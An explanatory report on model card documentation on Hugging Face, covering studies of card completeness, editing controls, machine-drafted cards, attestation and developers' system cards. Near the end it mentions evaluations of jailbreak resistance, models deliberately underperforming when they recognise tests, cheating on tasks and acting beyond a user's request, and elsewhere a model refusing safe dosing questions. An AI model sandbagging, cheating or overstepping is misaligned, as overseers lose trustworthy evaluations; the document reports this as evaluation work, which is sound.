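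The search can also miss useful warnings, such as "Do not use this model to decide who gets a loan", which contains none of the listed words. But the list is so broad that 75.2% is probably still an overestimate of the share of popular models with a card that discusses safety.

Liang and colleagues' method had a different weakness. Their software removed tables from the cards before analysing the text. They found performance results in only 26.9% of evaluation sections, but developers often put results in a table, so the real figure was probably higher. Their keywords assigned a category to 89.5% of sections, which they cite as evidence that the method was reliable, but this figure doesn't measure how many of those categories were correct.

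Reading cards by hand avoids some of these errors. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) started from all 55,280 models on Hugging Face on 4 July 2022. Of these, 21,902 (39.6%) had cards that weren't empty, which is close to the share three months later. Two of the researchers then read a random sample of 378 cards and compared each section with the 2018 format.

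They found a heading for intended use in 52.4% of the cards, but 31% of the cards had nothing under it, so only about 21% had any text on intended use. Training data had a heading in 57.7% of the cards and an empty section in 30.2%. In 21.6% of the cards, the section on model details had content that didn't match its title. One card out of 378 (0.3%) included ethical considerations. The cards without them included one for a model that generates tweets in the style of Mike Pence, the former US vice president.

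Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, collected 50 cards for popular Hugging Face models, 24 from GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and 28 from companies. For comparison, they added 30 GitHub documents that didn't mention model cards. They first tried to judge how well each document covered a topic, but different readers gave different scores, so they settled on 22 yes-or-no questions about whether a document contained a given kind of information, such as "Are ethical considerations discussed?"

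Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information were missing from more than half of the 132 documents. About a third described uses to avoid, and about a third discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% supported their discussion with measurements. The company and GitHub cards generally contained more information than the Hugging Face cards, only one of which discussed ethics or bias. On average, the Hugging Face cards were about as informative as the documents whose authors hadn't mentioned model cards. This suggests Hugging Face had achieved little by labelling every model's description file a "model card".

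Bhat and colleagues checked whether each document described the inputs that the model was designed for, but a document could pass with very little information. One card passed because it called its model a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model". From that, a programmer can learn that the input is Dutch text but not whether the model can handle slang or speech transcripts. The card for Nvidia's PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in pictures, also passed. It gives the required image size and warns that the model may fail in dark scenes and on objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden. A company could use those limits to decide where to put a camera.

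The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports much higher rates for 100 Hugging Face cards, with about 65% covering safety evaluation and about 60% covering bias or fairness. But it describes many of these entries as superficial, and the researchers chose the cards to cover a range of model types and sizes rather than sampling the hub at random. A figure such as "60% of cards discuss bias" is therefore of little use unless readers know which cards the researchers chose and what they counted as discussion.

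### Whether popular models have better cards

Researchers disagree about whether popular models are better documented. Most of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons are set side by side.

| Study | Models compared | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Top 100 by downloads, against all models with cards | Sections and length | Top 100 much fuller |
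| Wu and colleagues | Top 10%, against the bottom 80% of a filtered set | Length, code, links and other features | Popular cards longer, with more code and links |
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | More-downloaded half of 378 cards, against the other half | Content of each section | Moderate differences in some sections |
| Bhat and colleagues | 20 cards from the top 100, against 30 from ranks 101 to 370 | 22 yes-or-no questions | No significant difference |
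| Chae and colleagues | Models within the top 500 | Number of governance-related keywords | No meaningful relationship |

The first two comparisons found a difference between popular models and much less popular ones, while the last two looked only at models that were already popular and found none. Both findings can be true because the hub contains a huge number of models that few people use and few developers describe, so almost any popular model looks well documented beside them. Among the top few hundred models, downloads are a poor guide to what a card is like. In Chae and colleagues' data, popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of keywords.

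How many of the keywords a card contained depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity. Cards from Meta and Google contained many and Qwen's contained few, which suggests that each company follows its own habits regardless of how many people use its models. So a programmer choosing between two popular models can't assume that the one with more downloads has the better card.

The difference that Wu and colleagues found is also smaller than it sounds, because card lengths in the two groups overlap a lot. When they ranked models by downloads, the median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the unpopular group. When they ranked models by likes, the medians were 483 and 240. They summarise the difference with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random popular card is longer than a random unpopular one, minus the probability that it is shorter. For downloads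 it was 0.296, so, ignoring ties, the popular card would be longer about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if length and popularity were unrelated.

Their filters probably shrank the gap. They began with about 2.67 million models on 28 February 2026, then removed recent uploads, repositories under 300 MiB and models with fewer than two likes, which left 66,909 (2.5%). Even the "unpopular" models in this group had at least two likes, and the poorest cards on the hub are presumably among the 97.5% removed.

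Length is also a crude measure of quality. A developer can double a card's length by adding installation instructions, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't distinguish such a card from one that explains the model's limitations.

Whether more popular models are better documented can depend on the kind of popularity. Chakraborti and colleagues studied 7,092 models with open training data and found that those with more likes were somewhat more likely to document risks, although this result depended on how they set up the statistical analysis. They then looked at 789 of these models that had competed on a Hugging Face leaderboard, which ranked language models by their scores on six tests. In this group, more accurate models were less likely to document risks, with the odds falling by 53% for each standard deviation increase in accuracy. This may be because developers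 seeking a higher rank have little to gain from writing about limitations.

### An experiment on downloads

These comparisons can't show whether a good card makes a model more popular. A company with a large staff may produce both better models and better cards, and a developer may improve a card only after people start using the model. Liang and colleagues tried to test whether cards affect popularity by writing new ones themselves.

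The researchers selected 42 models that ranked in the top 5,000 by downloads, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had either no card or one of 100 words or fewer. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged 597 words, and each took about 40 minutes to write. They uploaded 26 of the cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They also chose 92 control models at random from those that met the same conditions, and did not change their cards.

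They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the change. Because some models had far more downloads than others, they divided each model's weekly downloads by its average from before the change. A value of 1.10 means downloads were 10% above that average.

The analysis uses a method called difference-in-differences:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × Treated + β₂ × After + β₃ × (Treated × After)

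Y is the adjusted number of downloads. "Treated" is 1 for models that received a new card and 0 for the controls, and "After" is 1 for the later three weeks and 0 for the earlier ones. The predicted change between the two periods is β₂ for control models, which represents the general change in downloads, and β₂ + β₃ for treated models. The difference between the two is β₃, the estimated effect of the card. For example, if downloads rose by 12% for treated models and 5% for controls, the estimate would be 7 percentage points.

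The two batches gave different results:

| | Models given a card | Change in their downloads (95% confidence interval) | Change for controls (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% (+0.5% to +4.4%) |
| Second batch | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change (p = 0.30) |

In the first batch, the estimated effect was 2.2 − 2.4 = −0.2 percentage points, which is close to zero. In the second, the treated models did significantly better than the controls (p = 0.01), but the interval runs from a modest gain to a very large one. Liang and colleagues don't give a combined estimate. They describe the overall effect as moderate, which overstates it because the larger batch showed no effect.

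They suggest that Thanksgiving, when fewer people were downloading models, may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads. The control models also went through the holiday, so comparing against them should already account for it. The other explanation they give, that the samples were small, seems more likely. With only 16 models, a few that happened to become popular in late November could have produced much of the 29%.

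Even a clear increase in downloads would not have shown whether model cards serve their main purpose. Downloads include automatic requests from software, and they don't show whether anyone read the card, understood it or chose a more suitable model. A good card should sometimes reduce downloads, because a programmer who learns that a model fails on short texts may choose a different one.

### Prompting developers to write more

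Developers who don't expect a card to bring more downloads may need another reason to spend 40 minutes on one. To test whether reminders would help, Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an add-on for the notebook software in which many data scientists write and run code. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code, explains each section when the user points at it, and links to good examples. It also warns the user about empty sections before exporting the card, and connects parts of the card to the code they describe.

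Sixteen people took part in the test, and half of them used DocML. Each received some code and a poor, incomplete card. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the documentation, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card. Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the fact that the model used race as an input, while none of the eight without it did.

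This evidence is encouraging but weak. If three of the 16 people would have written about ethics anyway, chance would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. One of the three also couldn't open DocML until the end of the second task because of a technical fault. The researchers had told everyone about model cards beforehand, so the test can't show how DocML would affect developers who had never heard of model cards or had forgotten about them.

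DocML didn't make people better at spotting mistakes. The researchers planted three contradictions between the card and the code for each person to correct, or 24 for each group of eight. The group with DocML fixed nine, and the group without it fixed ten.

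## Who writes, edits and checks a card, and how errors get in

On Hugging Face, whoever uploads a model also writes its card. *Building a model card*, a lesson in the company's online course, says that cards are "not a requirement when publishing models" and that developers can leave sections out.

### From upload to model page

A card on Hugging Face is a text file called README.md, which sits in the same folder as the model. It starts with a header for software, a list of labelled entries such as the language and the licence, followed by the main text for people. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site uses the header to filter search results, display the licence and link to the training datasets. The header for CamemBERT, a French language model, lists French, the permissive MIT licence and a dataset called OSCAR, so a programmer who searches for French models under that licence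 will find it.

The site displays false entries in the same way as true ones. If an uploader types "mit" for a model whose real licence forbids commercial use, the page will show an MIT licence and the model will appear in searches for MIT-licensed models. The software does catch some invalid entries. For example, the site's editing form offers a menu of common licences and accepts only valid labels for the model's task. Many programming libraries also fill in some entries automatically during the upload, so a header can look complete even if the developer has written nothing.

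Hugging Face provides a template for the card's main text. Its *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the writing among three roles: the developer who trains the model, a project organiser who knows its overall scope, and a "sociotechnic", such as a lawyer or sociologist, who can analyse the model's effects on society. The sociotechnic is supposed to write about bias and risks. A student who uploads a model alone has to fill all three roles and will probably skip the part on bias and risks.

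The template marks several entries as optional, including the assessment of societal impact and the name of any existing model that the developer fine-tuned (trained further) to make this one. The section on bias, risks and limitations isn't marked optional, but developers can still leave it out.

### What other people can change

Other users can propose edits to a card through a pull request or start a public discussion about it. Hugging Face's *Introducing Pull Requests and Discussions* suggests using these features to improve what cards disclose about ethical biases.

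The model's owner keeps most of the control. Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions* explains that owners can turn both features off. Anyone with permission to edit the model's files can lock a discussion to prevent new comments, or permanently hide a comment. Suppose a user comments that a medical model misreads doses given in micrograms. The owner can correct the card, do nothing, or hide the comment so that later visitors can't read it.

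Test scores are more open to outsiders. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes a feature, then in beta, that lets any user submit a score for any model. The score appears on the model's page before the owner accepts it, and the site records who added or changed it and when. Owners can still close the submission request or hide the score.

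The submitter has to provide only the test dataset, the task within it and the score. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* lists the date, the test settings and a link to the logs as optional. Someone could therefore report that a model got 41.2% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, without mentioning whether the model could use tools such as web search.

Labels beside the scores give readers some idea of where the scores came from. Readers may also see similar labels on other sites, such as Evaluation Cards, where the EvalEval project collects test results. EvalEval explains its label in *Get a verified checkmark*.

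| Label | What it means |
|---|---|
| "Verified" on Hugging Face | The test ran on Hugging Face's computing service, using a testing program called Inspect AI |
| "Community" on Hugging Face | Someone submitted the score in a request that the owner hasn't accepted |
| "Source" on Hugging Face | The entry links to test logs or another outside source |
| "Verified" on Evaluation Cards | The score came from the organisation's own account |

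A "verified" label on Hugging Face is evidence that the test took place, but on Evaluation Cards it is evidence only of who submitted the score. A company can therefore get the Evaluation Cards label for a score it made up.

The word "community" is also easy to misread, because it suggests that an outsider ran the test. In *Add community evaluation results for SWE-BENCH_VERIFIED*, a Hugging Face employee with the username nielsr used an automated request to add "community-provided" scores on a programming test to a model's page. The scores came from the model's own card, so they did not independently confirm the developer's figures.

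Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* describes model cards as an overview of a model's capabilities "from the author's perspective".

### Error, neglect and misrepresentation

Mitchell and colleagues, who invented the format, wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental. They therefore recommended using cards alongside other tools, including third-party audits, deliberate attempts to make a model fail, and better ways for users to report problems.

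A card can be wrong because of an error, neglect or misrepresentation, and readers usually can't tell which. Suppose a card lists 91% accuracy for a model that is right 84% of the time. The developer may have tested the wrong file. The figure may have been correct for last year's version, and nobody has updated it. Or the developer may have known about the lower figure and left it out.

These cases need different remedies. A developer who has made an honest mistake will probably welcome a correction, and one who has forgotten about the card may respond to a reminder. Neither will help if the developer already knows that the figure is misleading. Then someone has to repeat the test, or a law has to penalize false statements.

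### Missing risks and vague warnings

The most common failure in model cards is leaving information out. Few cards cover risks, partly because risks are hard to write about. Hugging Face's *User Studies* describes a 2022 survey of eight people, including two engineers, a lawyer and a policy manager. They ranked the section on bias, risks and limitations second among those they look at first, but also as the hardest to write.

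Hugging Face responded by collecting the wording already used in these sections of popular models' cards, grouping it by type of model and offering it as default text to people writing new cards. It also used its templates to generate cards for the 200 most-downloaded models. The company reports that this increased the number of cards. This probably also contributed to the repeated risk sections in the *RiskRAG* count.

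Default text can make a card less informative than a blank section would. A programmer who finds a standard paragraph about bias in the risk section may assume that somebody has examined this particular model, whereas an empty section shows that the developer has disclosed nothing.

Many developers who do write about risks are too vague for anyone to check their claims. Chae and colleagues give the example "may generate harmful content", which would be true of a model that does so once in a million answers and of one that does so in every second answer. They found that safety sections often relied on such warnings and didn't explain how the developers had tested the model, how it had failed or what kinds of misuse made it less safe.

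One proposal is a separate safety card for open-weight models. The developer would report how the model responds to direct harmful requests, reworded requests, role-play, gradual escalation over several messages, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). In the sample answer, the model refuses 95% of direct requests. The developer would also have to state the size of the test set, the date, and whether people or another model judged the answers. Someone who sent the model 200 similar requests and got only 140 refusals would then have good reason to dispute the card.

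The template would make safety claims easier to check, but it has nine parts with dozens of boxes to tick, and the student who skipped the risk section is unlikely to complete it. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform the public, but they argue that people who build on AI models are more capable readers than ordinary consumers. That is a fair point about readers, but it doesn't make the form easier to fill in. A careless developer could also tick "Resists multi-turn policy erosion" without having tested it, because the template asks for details only if the developer ran a test.

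### Results that other people can't repeat

A precise figure can also be misleading. According to Chae and colleagues' summary, a 2023 study by Jiang and colleagues of how people reuse Hugging Face models found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and how the same models performed in independent use. The problem has persisted. InfoQ reports that Hugging Face introduced its 2026 scoring feature partly because papers, cards and evaluation sites gave inconsistent results for the same models.

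Different test settings explain some of these gaps. A sample entry from Hugging Face shows how a developer might record a score of 64.59 for the language model Yi-34B on a set of science questions. The entry includes "25-Shot", which means that each prompt contained 25 solved examples. Someone who repeated the test without examples would probably get a different score, and wouldn't know why if the developer had left out that detail.

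Selective reporting is another source of error. If a developer trains ten versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on a different random set of 200 questions, the scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true accuracy, or roughly 75%. A developer who publishes only that score has reported a real result, but anyone who tests the same version on new questions should expect about 70%.

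Whether this counts as an error or as misrepresentation depends on what the developer knew. Many people would choose the best version without realising that its score was partly luck. A developer who knows this and still doesn't mention the other nine versions is misleading the reader.

A result can also be repeatable but wrong. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers. Everyone who runs the test will then get the same high score, although the model does much worse on questions it hasn't seen. Researchers call this contamination, and readers can't detect it from a card that doesn't describe the training data.

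### Old cards and altered copies

Cards also go out of date, because someone has to remember to update them with every release. Hugging Face shows a link to the newest version on an old model's page, but only if the owner adds the replacement's name to the card's header.

Documents can stop matching the models they describe as the models change, as happened with OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. Whisper converts sound into a chart of how loud each band of frequencies is over time. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) reports that the Whisper paper lists 80 bands, while the configuration file for the large-v3 version lists 128. An engineer who followed the paper would prepare the sound in the wrong format for that version.

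The problem is worse when other people alter a model and upload the result. They may fine-tune it, merge it with another model, or quantise it, which means storing its parameters less precisely to save memory. Hugging Face lets them name the original in the header and then links the two pages. But when Toma and colleagues tried to remove altered copies from a sample of popular models, they found that some cards didn't clearly identify the original.

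The card for a modified copy of a model can keep too much of the original card or too little. Suppose a speech recogniser's card includes a warning that the model makes many mistakes with Scottish accents. A developer fine-tunes the model on medical dictation and writes a new card that gives only its accuracy on medical terms. A hospital in Glasgow would have no warning about its doctors' accents. If the developer had copied the whole card instead, the hospital would have seen the warning, but also test results from before the fine-tuning, some of which might no longer be accurate.

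Old safety results are particularly unreliable, because further training can weaken a model's safeguards even if the developer didn't intend it. The template from Chae and colleagues therefore limits its safety claims to one specific release. People who alter the model may refer to the original safety card but may not copy it word for word, and they must repeat the safety tests after any significant change.

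Licence terms get lost in the same way. DeepSeek made its smaller "distilled" models by training other companies' models on its own model's outputs. Chae and colleagues point out that these distilled models have an MIT licence but are also subject to the terms of the original models. A programmer who noticed only the MIT label might break a condition in the original licence. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for instance, forbids certain uses. If someone uploads an altered Llama model and enters "apache-2.0" in the header, the page will show a licence without those restrictions, even though they still apply.

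Chae and colleagues suggest rewriting the Apache licence for AI models. The current version requires anyone who redistributes software to keep its copyright notice. Their version replaces the notice with a model card, so people who shared a model would presumably have to pass on its card. Fewer warnings would be lost, but altered models could end up with outdated cards.

### Models trained on other models' outputs

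A model can inherit faults from another model without containing any of that model's parameters. When training a smaller model, developers often use a large one to write example answers or to judge which of the smaller model's answers are better. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose this in a standard way, and called the result a "hidden heritage problem".

For example, a developer might ask a large model to write answers to 100,000 medical questions and train a small model on them. If the large model refuses to discuss safe doses of common painkillers, the small one may learn to refuse too. A pharmacist couldn't anticipate this from a card that describes the training data as "100,000 medical questions with answers". A buyer who uses two such models to check each other also wouldn't know that both learned from the same source and might make the same mistakes.

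Hugging Face's header has an entry for the original model, but it is for models that someone has fine-tuned, merged or otherwise altered, so it is of little use when a developer uses other models' outputs in training. Developers who fill in the safety card template are asked to name those models, explain how they used the outputs, and give the share of the training data that the models generated. They can also mark which effects they couldn't measure.

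A developer might leave an entry blank through neglect, for example by downloading a dataset without finding out that a model wrote it. A company might also leave it blank deliberately, to avoid admitting that its product was trained on the output of a competitor's model. The template has an "Unknown" box for developers who can't tell where their data came from, but a company could also tick it to conceal a source it knows.

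### Reputation, public correction and reflection

The experiment with newly written cards gave only weak evidence that good cards attract more downloads. This undercuts one of several reasons that supporters of voluntary cards can offer for expecting them to improve. Even popular models from well-known developers don't always have full cards. Chae and colleagues found that cards for models from DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI's open-weight family ranged from sparse to extensive.

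Reputation does seem to improve the parts of a card that people compare. Chakraborti and colleagues describe how participants in Hugging Face's language model leaderboard watched for contamination and reran tests to check developers' reported scores, so developers had good reason to report them accurately. But the leaderboard's results showed that higher accuracy didn't go with more openness about risks. Some developers may also worry that frank warnings will drive users away.

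Public editing works best for honest mistakes that outsiders can see. A user who notices the wrong licence or a broken code example can propose a correction, and most owners have no reason to refuse. Outsiders are much less able to correct a false description of the training data, because they haven't seen it. If the owner is deliberately misleading people, the owner can reject the correction. The critic can still publish the evidence elsewhere, but a programmer who reads only the card won't see it.

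Writing a card might also make developers think harder about their model. The small DocML trial offered some support for this. Chakraborti and colleagues also found that developers who reported test results were much more likely to document risks, even after allowing for factors such as the model's age and popularity. Testing a model may well alert developers to its limits, but careful developers could also be more likely both to report test results and to document risks.

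This benefit depends on the developer writing the card. Someone who accepts Hugging Face's default risk text needn't think about risks. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* also offers a tool that lets a coding agent handle the upload, the model card and the header. A developer who uses the tool could publish a card without reading it.

Finally, critics can challenge a claim once it is published, such as the racial gap on OpenAI's child-safety card. But OpenAI is famous, and experts read that card within days. Most cards for the more than two million models and datasets on Hugging Face will never get that kind of attention.

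Chae and colleagues argue that developers would find it harder to keep disclosing selectively if a model's card, use policy and licence all had to agree. Such a rule would expose some careless developers, such as one who warns against medical use in the card but allows it in the policy. It wouldn't expose a false test score, because the same company writes all three documents and can make them consistent. Chae and colleagues accept that self-reporting is a general weakness of this approach, and they also recommend outside audits, checks by the hub and independent tests.

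### Cards drafted by language models

If developers don't have time to write cards, language models could draft them. In August 2026, Toma and colleagues published two tools for this. MCTidy rearranges an existing card to fit a standard template, and MCGenie writes a new card from the model's other files, such as its configuration files and any associated paper.

They tested both tools on 48 long, detailed cards for popular Hugging Face models. MCTidy did well. In the typical card it lost 4.5% of the individual facts, and it put material in the wrong place in about 2% of sections. About 10% of sections needed corrections because it had added or misread something. These errors were most common in the sections on intended users and ethical considerations, where they occurred in 15 of the 48 cards. MCTidy tended to fill in intended users when the original card didn't specify any.

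Writing a card from scratch is harder. The table shows how many of the 48 cards had nothing in each field, first for the human-written cards and then for MCGenie's versions.

| Field | Empty in human-written cards | Empty in generated cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Licence | 14 | 25 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Out-of-scope uses | 19 | 16 |
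| Preprocessing of test data | 36 | 20 |
| Preprocessing of training data | 20 | 7 |
| All 32 fields (1,536 entries) | 512 | 530 |

MCGenie was good at finding technical details that developers hadn't copied into their cards. It was worse at caveats, which often depend on the developer's own experience with the model. Overall, it left slightly more fields empty than people did. The comparison was demanding because the researchers chose cards with at least 1,000 words of description. For a model with no card, a draft with about two-thirds of its fields filled in would be a clear improvement.

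However, MCGenie may help least with the models that most need a card, such as a student's undocumented model, which is unlikely to have a research paper. MCGenie relied heavily on the papers that came with 26 of the 48 models. When the researchers withheld these papers, the generated cards had nothing on ethical considerations for 18 of the 26 and no results for combinations of groups for any of them.

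To check accuracy, Toma and colleagues used two language models to compare each section with the files it cited, and a third to settle disagreements. The models found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%) and between one and three incorrect sections in each of the other 22. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as the wrong size for a dataset, and about 23% were claims that MCGenie had made up. Most of the rest involved references that the models couldn't confirm, sometimes only because they hadn't received the whole file.

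Some of the errors came from the sources. MCGenie copied the figure of 80 frequency bands for Whisper from the paper, but the configuration file gives a different number. For the language model BLOOM, the configuration file gives a vocabulary of 250,880 tokens and the paper gives 250,680. The extra 200 may be spare slots for later use, in which case both numbers are correct but measure different things. A generator that relies on its sources has to pick one number, although a person who knew the model could explain the difference.

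Another, more basic limit of the jury's test is that it counted a statement as correct if the developer's files supported it. If a developer's paper exaggerated the model's accuracy, MCGenie would copy the exaggeration into the card and the jury would mark it as correct. A generator can't correct a misleading source unless another file contradicts it.

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, built from 2,541 sets of documents. Each set contains a research paper, a GitHub page and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset. Language models drafted and edited a reference card from each set. Two human experts gave a sample of the reference cards average scores of 3.7 to 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.7 for unedited drafts.

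Zhang and colleagues then gave ten language models the papers alone and asked them to write the cards. They scored completeness as the share of fields filled in on the reference card that the model also filled in:

Completeness = fields filled in on both cards / fields filled in on the reference card

Three other language models rated the quality of the writing from 1 to 5. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct performed best on model cards, with a quality score of 4.55 and a completeness of 0.786, meaning it left out about 21% of the fields. GPT-5-Mini came second on quality with 4.28, but its completeness was only 0.216. A developer who judged its card by the quality of the writing might not notice that most of the fields were missing.

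Qwen's score may be too high. The same Qwen model had selected the evidence for the reference cards, so it may have been good at filling in fields that it had treated as important. A larger Qwen model was also one of the three judges.

Zhang and colleagues also let the model read the GitHub and Hugging Face pages, but found almost no improvement. They conclude that the model missed information scattered through long documents. Newer language models will probably miss less of it, but they can't supply results for tests that were never run. Across the ten models, completeness was above 0.7 for explicit facts such as model details and below 0.5 for abstract fields such as ethical considerations.

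Automated summaries can also change the meaning of what they summarise. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' policies, published a machine-written summary of Hugging Face's guidance on model cards, with a note that no person had read the summary. It describes "mandatory disclosure" of limitations, biases and training data, but Hugging Face wrote only that a card "should" describe them. A buyer who trusted the summary would think that Hugging Face required limitations to be disclosed for every model on its site.

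Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for a person to check, and warn that errors could spread when others reuse the cards. The developer is the best person to check them, but may not have time to read a card carefully after being too busy to write it.

### Test results with cryptographic proof

Another remedy is to make developers prove that they ran the tests they report. An attestation is a cryptographic proof that someone carried out a stated measurement or process on a particular model. In 2024, Duddu and colleagues proposed a system called Laminator that produces such proofs with special hardware, for cards that describe a model, its training data or its individual outputs. An attested test works roughly as follows:

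1. A protected area of the processor, which even the computer's owner can't tamper with, loads the model, the test data and the testing program. It calculates a digital fingerprint of each.
2. The processor runs the test inside the protected area.
3. It signs the score and the fingerprints with a secret key that the chip's security depends on.
4. A reader's software checks the signature and compares the model's fingerprint with that of the file the reader downloaded.

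A developer can't get a valid signature for an invented score without breaking the hardware's protection. The model's fingerprint also helps readers spot outdated cards and altered copies. Changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint, so the reader's software can warn that the score belongs to a different version.

Hugging Face's "verified" label is a simpler version of the same idea. Hugging Face accepts an optional token as proof that a test ran on its own service, so the reader has to trust Hugging Face instead of a chip manufacturer.

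Neither method shows that the developer chose a suitable test. The smile detector on the original model card could have an attested error rate on celebrity photographs and still do badly on family snapshots. The developer with ten versions of a model could get a valid attestation for each and publish only the attestation for the version that scored 75%. A score on questions that were in the training data could also have a valid attestation, though an attestation of the training data might help expose the overlap.

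Much of a card also can't be measured. A processor can't confirm that the listed uses are sensible or that the developer has mentioned every serious risk. Chae and colleagues suggest that developers sign the card itself, which would show who issued it and whether anyone had changed it since, but not whether its contents are correct.

Attestation would be more useful if someone other than the developer chose the test. For child-safety classifiers, François and colleagues propose a shared secret test set, which would prevent developers from picking an easy test or training on the answers.

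## System cards published by AI developers

Developers use the name "system card" for two kinds of document. One describes a whole product, including the software around the model. The other is the long safety report that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic publishes with a new model, and it is mostly about the model.

### Cards for whole products

In August 2018, two months before the model card paper appeared, researchers at IBM proposed FactSheets for AI services. A customer sends data to such a service and gets results back, but may never learn how many models produced them. The researchers borrowed from the declarations of conformity that manufacturers issue for their products. A supplier would describe the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance for customers to read before buying.

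Meta adopted the name "system card" in 2022 for documents about its ranking and recommendation systems. *Blueprints of Trust*, a 2025 paper by five employees of the software company Red Hat, summarises Meta's reasoning that risk arises where the data, model and product meet, so a description of the model alone would miss much of it. By 2025 Meta had 22 cards for the main AI systems behind Facebook and Instagram, and had added others for generative AI features. The cards explain to ordinary users which signals affect a ranking and which settings they can change. For example, an Instagram user who keeps seeing dog videos might learn that the app measures how long she watches each one. Microsoft publishes similar documents for its Copilot products but calls them Transparency Notes.

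### What a release report contains

The safety reports that come with new models have a different purpose. Developers use them to explain why they think a model is safe enough to release, and some laws now accept them as a form of disclosure. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is a recent example. Its main parts, up to page 92, are:

| Pages | Part | Topics |
|---|---|---|
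| 5–7 | Introduction | Executive summary |
| 8–12 | Safety and security mitigations | Training, safeguards during use, monitoring, account enforcement, access for approved users |
| 13–20 | Frontier safety overview | How Google assesses severe risks, and the role of outside testers |
| 21–54 | Misuse risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
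| 55–62 | Misuse safeguards | Which requests the safeguards cover, and how well they resist jailbreaks |
| 63 onwards | Loss of control | Automation of AI research, cheating on tasks, and actions that go beyond what the user asked for |

For each type of misuse, Google describes how someone might use the model to cause harm, then tests whether the model has reached a "critical capability level". This is Google's term for an ability that could lead to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Testers have to work hard to bring out the model's full abilities, because a low score might only mean they gave it poor instructions. The chapter on weapons also considers whether the model recognised the tests and deliberately did badly.

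Google ran its own assessments and arranged independent external testing for all three types of misuse. Anthropic's reports also include outside work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the company's November 2026 card section by section. The card includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and a report on the model's capabilities by METR, a non-profit evaluation group that has also reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports.

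One biology test illustrates the evidence in these reports. Teams had 16 hours to work on a problem involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) with help from Claude Mythos 5.2. Thirteen of the 16 participants believed they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These opinions and estimates are weaker evidence than a timed comparison with people who didn't have the model.

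Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that readers can't tell what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. He rejects Anthropic's conclusion that the model hasn't crossed a threshold related to the automation of AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was making such research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. Google's report also covers this topic and finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration", although AI is automating some parts of the work.

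Anthropic's cards also illustrate the difference between a model and a system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved. A biologist who reads that "the model" does well on a test of laboratory knowledge therefore needs to know which version the testers used, because Fable might refuse the same questions.

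### What the original format would add

A 200-page report can still lack information that Mitchell and colleagues wanted on a two-page card. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the June 2026 release of Fable 5, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. This leaves two of the nine fields they proposed, model details and training data, incomplete. These gaps probably remain, since Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences in the training section of the 5.2 card.

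Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to include a basic breakdown of the training data even when the data itself is secret. For example, a hospital that plans to use a model with Portuguese-speaking patients would want to know roughly how much Portuguese text the training data contains.

Google divides the information about Gemini 4 Argon between a safety report and a separate model card, which it updated on 13 October 2026, so a reader who wants all nine fields has to check both. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* refers the reader to yet another document, the card for the older Gemini 3 Flash, for known limitations, acceptable use, evaluation approach and safety policies. This saves repetition, but a programmer can't tell whether Google retested the new model and found the same limitations or just reused the entry.

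### Long, short and missing reports

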